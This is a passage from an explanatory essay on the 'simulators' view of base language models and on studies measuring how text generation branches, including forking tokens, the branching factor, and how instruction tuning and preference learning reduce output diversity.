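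A defender replied that janus was describing the text, not the inside of the network. The text is the state, and the model supplies the rule for how it changes. On this reading, the label does separate GPT from AlphaZero. If AlphaZero were given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, it would not continue in his style, because its training rewards strong moves whether or not Carlsen would play them.

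Another participant turned the theory into a method for predicting what a base model will write. The method is to work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, and to expect the model to write what that process would write next. If the prompt reads like a schoolchild's essay, the continuation should contain a schoolchild's mistakes, even if the model could avoid them. The method has exceptions, such as that a prompt that appears to come from a brilliant mathematician won't enable the model to factor an enormous number.

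The critic answered that this only restates the training task. The defender had already conceded that thinking in terms of simulators is no more accurate than thinking about next-token prediction, and claimed only that it expresses the same ideas in fewer words. For base models, that claim seems right. The simulator vocabulary can help users remember to try another prompt before they give up on a model, and help researchers avoid mistaking one character's opinions for the model's. The same advice follows from "next-token prediction", but few people would think of it from that phrase alone.

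The case is weaker for the assistants that most people use. In *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, Starlight writes that their training "foiled" some of janus's frameworks, because it rewards a model for acting as one stable, helpful character. Janus has since turned mainly to studying the personalities and welfare of chat models.

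## Measuring how much models branch, 2021 to 2026

### Deciding where to branch

Text branches more at some points than at others. While designing their interface, Reynolds and McDonell noticed that GPT-3 often gave a single token a probability above 99%, as it might halfway through a familiar name, and at other points spread its probability over many tokens. A tool that always generates three continuations wastes two of them in the middle of the name and misses plausible continuations where the probability is spread out.

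Their remedy was adaptive branching, in which the program draws distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, then grows a branch from each. With a threshold of 0.85, "good" and "evil" are enough for the toy prompt "The mentor was", because their probabilities add up to 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.99 passes the threshold alone, so the program grows only one branch.

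The rule counts likely tokens without checking where they lead. "Good" and "kind" would count as two branches even if the story continued the same way after both. Finding out which tokens change the story requires running the model many times from each one.

### Single tokens that change the outcome

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues measured branching in question answering. They compare generated text to a branching tree, citing janus's 2021 post on Loom among other sources. They hypothesized that a text contains a few forking tokens, where swapping one likely token for another changes the outcome. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state will probably answer Queen Elizabeth if it has just written "The current year is 2021", and King Charles if it has written "2024" instead.

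They had GPT-3.5 answer each question once, taking the likeliest token at every step. Then they returned to each position in that answer, tried every token with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten of them), and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers. This gave them the probability of each final answer at every position, and they used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes. One question took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so they analysed only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

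The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero on a simple coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of four names. It was 43% on multiple-choice exam questions and 27% on school maths problems. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at punctuation or common words. In a problem about electricity costs, continuations after an opening bracket mostly gave $3,528, while those after the word "by" mostly gave $504.

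Only 7% of the stories forked, about two out of 30. This is weak evidence about fiction in general, because the prompt required each story to end in one of two given ways.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model finishes an answer without drawing a token that would substantially change the outcome. The average ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the task. Small risks add up over a long text, so a 2% chance of drawing such a token at each of 100 steps leaves a 13% chance of avoiding them all.

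They concluded that GPT-3.5 was more chaotic than its confident final answers suggested. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, found real forks, but fewer than the first graphs seemed to show. With 30 samples, an estimate of an answer whose true share is 50% is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so a graph of such estimates looks jagged even if the true share stays constant. The follow-up used two 8-billion-parameter models and took 200 samples per position on 100 exam questions, and 1,000 samples on two of the questions. Most of the jaggedness disappeared, leaving long smooth stretches with a few sharp forks. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as chance alone would predict.

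Two other papers from 2026 confirm that small tokens can matter. In a maths problem from *The Direction of Ignorance*, a small Llama model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then failed to count the birthday host. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the answer right. *Fork-Think with Confidence* used forks to generate alternative solutions to competition maths problems, and found that the most common forking tokens were symbols such as "=", "−" and "x".

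### The branching factor

Forks show where a text can change course. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how wide the tree is on average. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens per step:

branching factor = exp(*H* ÷ *N*)

Here *N* is the length of the output in tokens and *H* is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, in natural-log units. For the first step of the toy example:

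*H* = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.898, and exp(0.898) ≈ 2.45

The three unequal options are as unpredictable as 2.45 equally likely ones. Three equally likely options would give 3, and a token that was certain to come next would give 1.

Nobody can add up the entropy over every path, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt and averaged over those. For short outputs, they computed the entropy at each step. For long ones, they used the average negative logarithm of the sampled tokens' probabilities, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. At each step, they kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the toy example, this removes "missing", leaves "good" and "evil" at 2/3 and 1/3, and lowers the branching factor to 1.89.

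They compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 on exam questions, news articles, stories, writing with banned words, and strings of random characters. Overall, alignment tuning made the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the start of an output it could be ten times smaller, falling from about 12 to 1.2. Over ten steps, a constant branching factor of 12 gives about 62 billion effective paths, while one of 1.2 gives about six. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

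The gap also depends on the sampling settings. On science exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, with worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 1.31 as a base model and 1.28 after tuning. Raising the temperature to 1 and keeping the unlikely tokens lowered the base model's accuracy from 78% to 63.5%, but lowered the tuned model's only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, in base and tuned models alike. It fell even after random characters, which wouldn't be expected to rule out continuations the way sentences in a story do. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model went on writing. They conclude that a model reduces its own branching by conditioning on the text it has written, and that tuning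 lowers the branching factor from the start and speeds up the early decline.

They also advise branching early to get varied answers, because accuracy fell when they resampled a reasoning model's answers from a late position. That result is hard to interpret, because a new continuation drawn under the same settings should be right as often, on average, as the one it replaces. Something else in the set-up may have differed. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, by contrast, forking very early often lowered accuracy.

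An average branching factor doesn't show how the branching is distributed. Two choices followed by two more give an average of 2, and so do four choices followed by a certain token. The average also doesn't distinguish changes of wording from changes of plot. Even a constant branching factor of 1.2 allows about 80 million effective paths over 100 tokens, but all of them could be versions of the same story. A token with a 1% chance barely raises the branching factor, even if it would greatly change what follows. GPT-3.5, itself a tuned model, can therefore have a narrow tree that still contains important forks.

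### How tuning narrows the tree

Janus had described the narrowing well before anyone measured it this way. In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave varied replies. The tuned model almost always replied that there is no one answer, and gave many of the tokens in its reply a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Janus wrote that a base model's continuations branch immediately into "wildly different continuities", and thought that the tuned model's no longer did.

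Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. The temperature formula explains why. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and a hundred others, a few sensible and most absurd, share the remaining 0.01 equally, a temperature of 2 lowers the most likely token to about 0.5. The other half is still shared equally among the hundred, so most of it goes to absurd tokens.

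Janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, but corrected the post after learning that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a LessWrong post from 2023, then tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and across several prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. One commenter replied that next-token entropy may be the wrong thing to measure. If every story ends in a wedding party, the stories have become less varied even if the text leading there is as unpredictable as before.

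Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, avoided that problem by comparing the meanings of whole outputs. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
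|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitation narrowed the models' output most, especially in Think, whose training examples came from only two other models. In the older OLMo-2, Yang and colleagues found that imitation narrowed the 7-billion-parameter model most, but preference learning had the largest effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. The RL-Zero result doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause, because RL-Zero was rewarded mainly for maths, code and following instructions.

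Preference learning can narrow a model even when the people rating its answers disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces this to the penalty meant to keep the tuned model close to the original. In the standard method, the ideal tuned model multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(reward difference ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model is evenly split and 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the usual reward formula gives a difference of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4). With β at 0.1, the new odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model chooses the first answer over the second about 98% of the time. The 2023 post had argued that the same penalty should preserve variety, but it does so only if it is strong enough.

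Yang and colleagues had the base Llama-3-70B write answers, with a much smaller tuned model supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor then fell quickly. They infer that the predictable paths already exist in the base model and that tuning steers it onto them with stock openings such as "Sure". The experiment shows that a few words are enough to reduce branching, but it doesn't rule out other effects of tuning.

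*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) supports the inference. It found that a base model's output can predict which answer tuned models will settle on, even across model families. Janus had seen no such link between the numbers that davinci and text-davinci-002 gave most often. But davinci was the wrong base model to compare. A reader of the 2023 post pointed out that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002.

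### Fewer worlds or fewer mistakes

Some of the lost branches are wrong answers. A base model that gives ten different answers to a sum is more diverse than one that gives the right answer ten times. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison using only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, but on a programming test only 38% did.

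Counting only good outputs can reverse the result. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that tuned models produce a greater variety of valid outputs than base models. Their valid outputs are more repetitive, but there are so many more of them that the total variety is higher. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) scored diversity and quality separately for Llama-3-8B. The base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, and the tuned model's scored 5.95 times as high for quality. The tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants one usable answer, but a Loom user, who expects to throw most branches away, may reasonably prefer the base model.

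Further training does not always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found models that were more varied than the human data they should match, and showed that training on such data could correct either too much or too little variety. The prompt also affects how varied a model's answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models all converge on similar answers. Asking a model to write as a poet raised the effective number of ideas from 3.34 to 3.99, and the study argues that if a prompt can shift the measurement, the measurement alone can't show that training is the cause. The Olmo 3 comparison is better evidence about the effect of training, because the training changed while the settings stayed the same.

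The narrowness persists in newer models. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash for varied teaching materials. The request cut the overlap in wording between outputs by about a third, but the overlap was still 66% higher than among human teachers' texts. For maths problems, a quarter to a half of the improvement disappeared when the researchers masked interchangeable details.

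The 2021 essay therefore holds up fairly well as a description of GPT-3. Base models branch widely, especially at the start of a text, where the prompt has settled least. The description is still formally true of assistants, since almost every token keeps some probability, but most of that probability lies on a few similar answers. Starlight is right that training upset janus's early frameworks, but attributes this too narrowly to feedback training, because training a model to imitate example answers can narrow its output as much or more.

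Some researchers now build systems to supply the branches that models leave out. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that a chatbot answers an open question such as "Should we fear death?" with a single confident reply. Their system identifies the decisions behind an answer, such as whether death is a loss or merely an end, and lets the user change each one and see where it leads. In a study with 15 people, all five who had written a philosophical essay revised it after exploring these alternatives. They had already spent up to 20 minutes on the question with an ordinary chatbot, so some of the revisions may have come from the extra time to think.
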